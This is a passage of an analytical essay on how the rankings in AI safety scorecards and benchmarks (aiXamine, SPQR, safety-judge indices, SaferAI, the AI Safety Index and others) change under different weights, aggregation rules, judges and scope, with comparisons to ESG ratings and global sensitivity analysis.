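The reason for each profile doesn't depend on which model wins. A hospital has good grounds to care about privacy, for example. But Deniz and colleagues print only what each profile emphasizes, not the weights, so an outsider can't tell whether the healthcare profile doubles the weight of privacy or quadruples it.

Kendall's tau between two profiles averages 0.455, so on average about 27% of the pairs among the fifteen models change order when a reader switches profiles. Eight of the fifteen move by more than five places between their best and worst ranks. GPT-4o moves the most, from first for research to 14th for code. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast never move by more than two places.

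How far a model trails the winner matters to a buyer as well as its rank. GPT-5 mini is never more than 2.4 points behind the winner, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't yet know how they will use the model. GPT-4o is riskier, because a buyer who chose it for research and then used it to write code would have a model 9.1 points below the best one for coding.

### Why the leaders trade places

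Here too, models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. Across all the models, the scores for jailbreak robustness and over-refusal correlate at −0.39, where a higher over-refusal score means fewer harmless requests refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on jailbreak robustness but 12 points behind on over-refusal, so weights that favor security help Claude Haiku 4.5, while weights that favor customer service help Gemini 3 Flash.

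Privacy scores are nearly unrelated to scores in the other eight areas. The correlations have an average size of 0.13, and only two of the eight are statistically significant. Extra weight on privacy can therefore move almost any model up or down, regardless of its scores in the other areas.

The conflict is sharper among the top fifteen models, whose published scores for jailbreak robustness and privacy correlate at −0.69. Selection probably explains part of this, because models that are weak in both areas rarely make the top fifteen and few models are strong in both. Qwen3.5-27B scores 99.5 for jailbreak robustness and 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o scores 51.4 and 91.1. No model in the top fifteen matches or beats another on every score.

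These two areas also have the widest spread. Among the top fifteen models, scores range over 48 points for jailbreak robustness and 43 for privacy, but only 8 for unfamiliar inputs. The nine areas therefore have very unequal influence despite their equal weights. Without jailbreak robustness, the plain average would rank Gemini 3 Flash first and move GPT-4o from seventh to second and Claude Haiku 4.5 from fourth to seventh.

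GPT-4o's strength in privacy comes almost entirely from one of four tests, which prompts models to reproduce email addresses from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o scores about 96 on this test and GPT-5 mini about 10. On the other three privacy tests, GPT-4o averages 89.4 and GPT-5 mini 89.1. Without the email test, Gemini 3 Flash would overtake GPT-4o in the research profile if privacy had more than about 9% of the weight. It does, because this profile gives privacy more than the 11% it would have under equal weights.

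### Random weights and broad tiers

Deniz and colleagues ranked models under 10,000 random weightings. Four models shared 82% of the first places, and the same four led on the plain average. Kendall's tau between the plain-average ranking and a randomly weighted one averaged 0.775, so about 11% of model pairs changed order. On average, about two-thirds of the plain-average top five stayed in the top five.

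Deniz and colleagues conclude that broad tiers are stable but the order within them is not. That seems right, though the two values of tau aren't directly comparable, because the higher one covers all the models, including some that would rank low under any sensible weights. The lowest average they report, 50.9 for a model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, is 31 points below GPT-5 mini's, while only 8.4 points separate first place from 20th.

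Many of the random weightings would also be hard to defend, since about 53% of them give at least one of the nine areas less than 1% of the weight. The six profiles are therefore better evidence of how rankings change under defensible weights, and they still produce four different winners.

Foster and colleagues' measure r helps show which models could overtake the leader. It is the amount of weight that would have to shift toward a rival's best component for the rival to tie with the leader.

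| Rival to GPT-5 mini | Points behind on the plain average | Rival's largest lead in any area | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.2 | 7.9 (fairness) | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 21.7 (privacy) | 15% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.8 | 1.4 (safety alignment) | 81% |

GPT-4o trails GPT-5 mini by three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash does, but it would need only a slightly larger change in weights to overtake GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast is two points behind GPT-4o, yet it could take the lead only under weights that few people would defend.

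### Two rankings that barely moved

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven methods for preventing image generators from producing harmful pictures. These safeguards can fail when someone trains the model further, even on harmless images. The SPQR score is the harmonic mean of four parts: safety, how closely the pictures follow the request, image quality, and how well the safety survives further training.

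Alam and colleagues recalculated the ranking in nine ways. Three variants changed the normalization, three changed a constant in the robustness formula, and three changed the weights, by doubling the weight on safety, doubling the weight on robustness, or tripling the weight on robustness. The same three methods stayed on top in all nine, and the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was never below 0.964.

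RECE stays in first place under other reasonable weights. It beats the runner-up, UCE, on three parts of the score and trails by only 0.004 on following requests. UCE would catch up only if that part had about 85% of the weight.

Third place is much less secure than it appears from the test. ESD is third with 0.866, and SPM is fourth with 0.865. ESD is better on safety and image quality, SPM is better at following requests, and they tie on robustness. Extra weight on safety helps ESD, and extra weight on robustness helps neither, so none of the three weightings could have put SPM ahead. Raising the weight for following requests from 25% to about 30% probably would, although the exact figure is uncertain because the scores are rounded.

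These results also come from further training on everyday photographs. When Alam and colleagues instead used captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, RECE led a method called MACE by 0.886 to 0.878. Doubling the weight of safety would put MACE first here, although it left the original ranking unchanged.

The second stable case is a ranking of safety judges, which are language models that read a record of what an AI agent did and decide whether it broke a written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, scored judges on three kinds of failure:

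- changing a verdict when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning, beyond the changes that occur when the judge simply repeats the task (weight 40%)
- moving in the wrong direction when the policy becomes more lenient (30%)
- having a large share of its changed verdicts occur in clear cases under a policy with the same meaning (30%)

Weng and colleagues scored four judges under 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4 mini came first under essentially all of them. They say this is because it does best on all three parts of the score, but it does best on only two. On the third, one of its 123 changed verdicts went the wrong way when the policy became more lenient, while none of the other judges' did. Because this difference is tiny, GPT-5.4 mini loses first place only when the third part gets nearly all the weight, which happens in roughly 1.5% of possible weightings.

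The same formula gives a less stable ranking with a different policy text, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.66 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.64. DeepSeek changes fewer verdicts after rewording, but GPT-5.4 mini has a slightly smaller share of changes in clear cases. GPT-5.4 mini would lead if the third part of the formula had more than 1.8 times the weight of the first, instead of three-quarters of it. The ranking in the first test was stable because of the particular scores, so it won't always be stable in other uses of the formula.

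### A crowded leaderboard for capabilities

Capability tests are a useful comparison because they cover far more models than safety tests do. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six tests. They drew random weights using four values of the Dirichlet parameter α, which controls how close the weights stay to equal. The middle column gives the standard deviation of each weight around its equal share of 16.7%.

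| α | Typical deviation from 16.7% | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

In the second row, most weights lie between about 10% and 23%, a range that many people would find reasonable. The leader still changes in about one draw in five. With every set of weights equally likely (α = 1), 23 different models came first in at least one draw.

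The six tests overlap heavily. Sha and Zhao estimate that they provide roughly as much information as 1.7 independent tests, and two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Because of this overlap, other weights may change the overall order little, but they can still change which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao gave MMLU-Pro a weight of zero, tau with the original ranking was 0.946 and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth.

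A change of leader doesn't always matter much to users, because several models at the top may be almost equally good and some are variants of the same base model. The change matters more to someone with a specific need. For example, the overall leader ranks only 441st on the mathematics test.

### What makes a first place hold

aiXamine differs from the two stable safety rankings in the lowest r among the leader's rivals. r also applies to SPQR, which uses a harmonic mean, because ranking methods by a harmonic mean is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum of the reciprocals of their scores.

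| Ranking | Rival with the lowest r | Parts on which this rival leads | r | First place under other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiXamine, 121 models | Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 9 | 14% | Four leaders under six profiles |
| SPQR, 11 methods | MACE | 1 of 4 | 70% | Same leader under all three weightings |
| Safety judges, 4 judges | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 3 | 85% | Same leader in nearly all of 2,000 draws |

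In the two stable rankings, the leader comes close to dominating its rivals. Trailing on one part has little effect on the leader's rank if the gap is small or if the leader is far ahead on another part. RECE, for instance, trails MACE on safety by 0.058 but leads it on robustness by 0.323.

Conflict between the parts makes near-dominance rare. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardized scores correlate at ρ, no sum of them with positive weights can correlate with both at more than

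√((1 + ρ) / 2)

On aiXamine, jailbreak robustness and over-refusal are negatively correlated (ρ = −0.39), so a score made from these two alone can't correlate above 0.55 with both. Shifting weight from one to the other would favor a different kind of model.

Whether new weights change first place depends on how benchmark scores correlate among the contenders, which may differ from how they correlate among all models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 that favors well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the difference to the sizes of the selected models, though some of it remains when they control for size.

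The leader is also more likely to be overtaken when it has more competitors. If each rival independently had a 2% chance of passing the leader under a randomly chosen weighting, at least one of 10 rivals would pass it 18% of the time, and at least one of 50 would do so 64% of the time. Real rivals aren't independent, since similar models rise and fall together, but the winner is still much more likely to change on a leaderboard with thousands of models than in an index of four judges.

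A publisher can therefore get a reassuring result by testing only weights that don't help the closest rival, as happened with third place in SPQR. A better test would, for each close rival, raise the weight of the part where that rival has its largest lead and report how much the weight can increase before the order changes.

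## Do weights matter more than the other choices behind a score?

The evidence so far suggests that when two scorecards disagree about a company or a model, the main cause is more often what they cover or how they grade it than how they weight the parts. But weights can decide the order when scores are close, and they can strengthen or weaken the effect of the other choices. A builder has to vary weights and those other choices together to compare their effects fairly.

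### Varying every choice at once

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed that builders test an index this way while still building it. The method, global sensitivity analysis, has five steps.

1. List every choice that a reasonable builder could have made differently, such as the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scale, the weights, the aggregation rule and the graders. Write down the alternatives for each.
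2. Draw one alternative for every choice at random.
3. Rebuild the score with those choices and rank the companies again.
4. Measure how far the ranking moved. A common measure, Y, is the average number of places by which companies moved up or down from the published ranking.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, then work out how much of the variance in Y comes from each choice.

The last step uses two numbers. The first-order index of a choice Xᵢ is

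Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

To calculate it for the aggregation rule, the first step is to average the shift separately for the draws that used an arithmetic mean and those that used a geometric mean. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is the share that the aggregation rule explains by itself. Paruolo and colleagues used the same formula, the correlation ratio, to measure the influence of indicators.

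The total index also counts what a choice does in combination with others:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

To compute the total index for the aggregation rule, one holds every other choice fixed, varies only the rule, and averages the resulting variance over all settings of the other choices. The gap between the total and first-order indices measures interactions, meaning effects that depend on the builder's other choices. If the choices are drawn independently, the first-order indices add up to at most 1, but the total indices can add up to more because an interaction counts toward every choice involved in it.

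### A small example with SaferAI's grades

SaferAI's domain scores for twelve companies are enough for an example with three choices:

- Weights: 25% for each domain, or 40% for risk treatment and 20% for each of the others.
- Scale: the raw scores, or each score divided by the domain's "peer ceiling", the score for adopting every rival's best practice.
- Aggregation: an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

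These make only eight combinations, so random draws are unnecessary. Dividing a domain's scores by a constant doesn't change a ranking by geometric mean, so each of the last two rows covers two combinations.

| Aggregation | Scale | Weights | Average shift in places | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Raw | Equal (as published) | 0 | Anthropic |
| Arithmetic | Raw | 40% on treatment | 0.42 | Anthropic |
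| Arithmetic | Peer ceiling | Equal | 0.58 | OpenAI |
| Arithmetic | Peer ceiling | 40% on treatment | 0.25 | OpenAI |
| Geometric | Either | Equal | 0.42 | OpenAI |
| Geometric | Either | 40% on treatment | 0.42 | OpenAI |

The indices for the average shift are:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.4% | 69% |
| Scale | 10% | 89% |
| Aggregation | 10% | 55% |

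The effect of weights depends on the scale used for the scores. On raw scores, putting more weight on treatment moves the ranking away from the published one, increasing the shift from 0 to 0.42 places. On the peer-ceiling scale, it moves the ranking back, reducing the shift from 0.58 to 0.25 places. Weights hardly matter by the first-order index because it compares average shifts, which are 0.35 places with equal weights and 0.38 with the other weights.

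Changing only the weights shifts companies by 0.42 places on average, and changing only the scale shifts them by 0.58. Changing both shifts them by just 0.25, which a builder who changes one choice at a time would miss.

The answer also depends on what the reader wants to know. In every row, the scale and the aggregation rule determine which company comes first, and these weights make no difference. (OpenAI's lead in the last row is fragile because it is less than 0.1 points and the scores are rounded.) Other weights could change this conclusion. If risk analysis had 40% and governance 15%, OpenAI would come first even with raw scores and an arithmetic mean. A builder can therefore make any choice look harmless by listing only alternatives that differ little from it.

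### An audit of a country ranking

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Their index ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI, using 38 indicators grouped into three pillars. AI policy gets 60% of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection get 30%, and the work of civil society organizations gets 10%.

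An audit compared 47 versions of the ranking. Of these, 42 covered every combination of seven ways to normalize the data, three choices of weights (published, equal, or random within a fixed range) and two ways to aggregate the pillars. The other five used only each country's rank on each indicator or pillar.

Changing the normalization method affected the ranking least. Changing the weights affected it more, and equal weights moved it further than random weights did because the random weights stayed closer to the published ones. The largest changes came from using geometric means and from a method that compares countries in pairs, pillar by pillar.

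Geometric means had this effect even though the auditors softened them. Many countries have zeros in the data, so the auditors added 50 to every pillar score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. A country with pillar scores of 0, 60 and 60 would get 40 from an equally weighted arithmetic mean, 0 from an ordinary geometric mean and about 35 from the softened one. An ordinary geometric mean would probably have changed the ranking much more.

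Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for each country:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

The ranges show which countries the published choices favor, which a symmetric range such as "plus or minus 15" would hide. China could fall by 30 places but rise by only two, while South Africa could rise by 29 and fall by two.

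However, the ranges are narrower than the audit's own results justify. They come from 15 versions that all use an arithmetic mean and a linear scale, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this keeps the ranges consistent with the assumptions of the index. But it also leaves out the choice of mean, which moved the ranking most, so the ranges show how secure a rank is only if the arithmetic mean is the right choice.

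Leaving out single indicators had little effect. Dropping the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 places, or an average of about a quarter of a place. Filling gaps in the data also mattered little for most countries, though Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more when the auditors replaced missing values with zeros.

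In their audit, Adeleke and colleagues rank the choices by their effect but don't give variance shares. They do report an interaction, in which geometric means changed the ranking most when combined with equal weights. The 42 versions cover every combination of the choices tested, so they could calculate first-order and total indices from the rankings they already have.

### What a scorecard covers

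The choice of what to assess can matter more than any of this. According to Stelling and colleagues, this choice explains why SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI grades written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit about how it models risks and monitors models after release. Google DeepMind's rely more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earn less credit than a firm promise.

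Changing the weights could remove only part of this disagreement. More weight on risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on SaferAI's scorecard too, but even if that domain got all the weight, Google DeepMind would lead by only 27% to 20%, whereas its score on AI Lab Watch is four times Meta's. No weights could put Meta ahead on AI Lab Watch or the AI Safety Index, because Google DeepMind has the better score in every category of both.

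Scope may not be the whole explanation, though. The AI Safety Index's domain for safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and in July 2026 its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in that domain. SaferAI had updated its ratings by then, so the evidence may have changed. The two sets of graders may also have read similar documents and come to different conclusions.

### Who or what does the grading

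For AI models, the grader is often another AI model, called a judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of the judge's instructions matters. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each answer as harmful or not under 12 versions of the instructions, all of which defined harm in the same way.

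The judge called anywhere from 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, and most of the variation came from superficial rewording. Across the six models, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 points, and rewording alone could produce a gap of 10.8 points.

The ranking was steadier than the rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two versions of the instructions averaged 0.89, meaning that fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order on average. DeepSeek V3 stayed the least safe and MiniMax M2 the safest, while the order changed in the middle of the table, especially between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 84% of Zhang's resamples of the requests, at least two versions of the instructions ranked these two models differently. In a further test with three different judge models, average tau fell to 0.74, or about two pairs in 15 changing order. That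 test changed both the wording and the judge, so it can't separate their effects.

None of this shows which instructions are best, because Zhang had no human judgments to compare them with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge as well as one of the six models, and rewording its instructions might not remove a bias toward its own answers.

Weights affect how much the judge can change the total. For copyright requests, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, and in every other category it varied by at most 5.4 points. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 requests, so it has 25% of the weight in a plain average and can add up to 9.9 points of variation to the total. If the seven categories had equal weights, it could add at most 5.7 points.

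Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the questions from the grading in five safety benchmarks, all with categories based on AI providers' usage policies. They had 13 open models answer each benchmark's questions, then scored the same answers with all five grading methods.

Changing the grading method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points compared with 9.9. This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. One grading method labeled 97% of answers to its own benchmark's questions unsafe, while the method that was strictest about evidence labeled 12% of the same answers unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the first method out of the rankings because it barely distinguished between models.

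One model specialized in finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the questions and the grading method. Two other specialized models each moved across six. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models modified to stop refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. As with changes in weights, ranks in the middle of the table were the least stable.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Giving privacy more weight therefore makes the composite score depend more on which benchmark is chosen.

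### Which differences can change a rank

A harsh judge may lower every model's score without changing the order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that shifts common to all models cancel out in comparisons made under the same conditions. A choice such as which judge to use can therefore explain much of the variation in scores without affecting the ranking.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold. A scaffold is software that turns a model into an agent, for example by splitting a task into steps. The table breaks down the variance in 60,112 results, each marked safe or unsafe.

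| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | None if all models take the same benchmarks |
| Different models doing well on different benchmarks | 1.9% | Can change it |
| Model | 1.5% | The difference a ranking is meant to show |
| Different benchmarks responding differently to scaffolds | 1.5% | None if all models use the same scaffolds |
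| Different models responding differently to scaffolds | 0.5% | Can change it |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | None if all models use the same scaffolds |
| Everything else | 77.6% | Mostly averages out over many questions |

The benchmark explains ten times as much variance in scores as the model does, but mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Rankings depend on how models differ from each other, and they differ slightly more in which benchmarks suit them (1.9% of the variance) than in their overall safety (1.5%). Weights can reorder models only because different benchmarks suit different models.

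A standard measure of whether a ranking would hold up on other tests is the generalizability coefficient, which *AI Cartography* (2026) defines as the ratio of true variance to expected observed variance:

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(error))

The error term includes variation from different models doing well on different benchmarks, and it shrinks with more benchmarks. A G of 1 means the average score would rank models the same way on any similar set of tests, and a G of 0 means the average score gives no information about how they rank in general.

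Gringras estimates G at 0.25 for the average of the four benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concludes that the data don't support basing deployment decisions on a single safety score. That conclusion is fair, but the interval is too wide to show that composite scores are unreliable. The estimate uses only five models, because one other lacked results on a benchmark. Gringras did not test different weights, but dropping the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raises the estimate to 0.58, so the choice of benchmarks may matter a great deal here.

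Evaluation choices affect safety scores less when the tested models differ a lot. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) split the variance in safety scores among the tested model, the model that questioned it and the judge. The tested model was the largest source in every comparison, but the questioner and judge mattered more when the comparison did not mix safety-trained models with versions stripped of their refusals. Grading choices probably matter most in comparisons of leading models with similar safety training.

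### A precedent from corporate ratings

Investors faced the same problem earlier with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies.

The six agencies used 709 indicators between them. Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to find the category weights that best reproduced each agency's ratings, which explained between 79% and 99% of the variance. This let them split the difference between any two agencies' ratings of a company into three parts:

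difference = scope + measurement + weights

Scope is the part of the difference between two agencies' scores that comes from categories only one of them covers. Measurement is the part that remains on the shared categories when both agencies' scores get the same weights, and the rest comes from weights.

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
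| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |

A share can be negative when differences in weights partly offset differences in scope. Weights never accounted for more than 22%. Berg and colleagues got similar results with data from another year and with a different set of categories. When they used an alternative method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

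The agencies weighted categories differently. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labor practices. The weights probably mattered little because companies that an agency scored highly in one category tended to score highly in its others. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories were enough to explain 75% of the rating.

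Part of the reason may be what Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, and this explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest that analysts who specialize in particular companies may let their general opinion of a company color every grade. They also learned that some agencies won't give a good score on a question the company left unanswered. Both could happen in the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers grade whole companies and rely partly on a survey that some companies didn't return. The close correlation between its domain grades could reflect real differences in how seriously companies take safety, a rater effect, or both.

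There are two reasons not to apply the 6% directly to AI scorecards. First, the line between scope and weights is partly a matter of definition, since leaving out a category is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Together, scope and weights account for 44% of the disagreement, much closer to the 56% from measurement. Second, Berg and colleagues measured differences in ratings among hundreds of companies, not changes in rank among a few close rivals. When 0.01 points separate two companies, even a minor source of disagreement can reverse their order.

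### What a full analysis of a safety score would need

Nobody seems to have published a global sensitivity analysis of a safety score for AI companies or models. Gringras comes close by splitting the variance among models, benchmarks and scaffolds, but does not vary the weights or the aggregation rule.

SaferAI's scorecard would be the easiest place to start, because Stelling and colleagues publish all 780 grades and the weights. Anyone could vary the weights, the aggregation rule, the set of indicators and the percentages assigned to verbal grades such as "partially addressed". But the scorecard lacks a second, independent set of grades. One researcher first graded three of the domains and another graded governance. Two more then reviewed the grades, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This probably improved the grades, but it also removed the evidence of how much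 careful graders differ. Publishing the pre-review grades would help, and having a second team grade even a sample of the indicators would help more.

The AI Safety Index already has several graders, but the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A full analysis could vary these choices:

| Choice | Alternatives to draw from | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Panels of seven drawn at random from the actual reviewers, with repeats | Each reviewer's grades |
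| Domain weights | Any weights that give each domain between 10% and 25% | Unrounded domain scores |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, or geometric mean with a small positive value for an F | Unrounded domain scores |
| Scope | All six domains, or any five | Unrounded domain scores |
| Survey | Count the companies' answers, or ignore them | A second round of grading without the survey |

Readers need the individual grades to tell how far reviewers' errors cancel out in the average. Suppose that seven reviewers' grades for a company in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.7 grade points. If the errors are independent across reviewers, domains and companies, the difference between two companies' totals has a standard error of about 0.15, and Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be fairly secure. But if each reviewer is equally generous or harsh to a company in all six domains, the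 standard error is about 0.37, as large as the lead.

The institute could run this analysis itself and publish only the indices and the range of ranks for each company, which would keep the reviewers' grades confidential.

For model rankings, judging the answers takes the most resources. A publisher can save each model's answers and have several judges grade the same ones, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did. Trying thousands of combinations of judges, benchmarks, scales, weights and aggregation rules then takes only arithmetic. The publisher should calculate separate indices for the average shift in rank and for whether the leader changes, because in SaferAI's case the same weights were important for one and irrelevant to the other.
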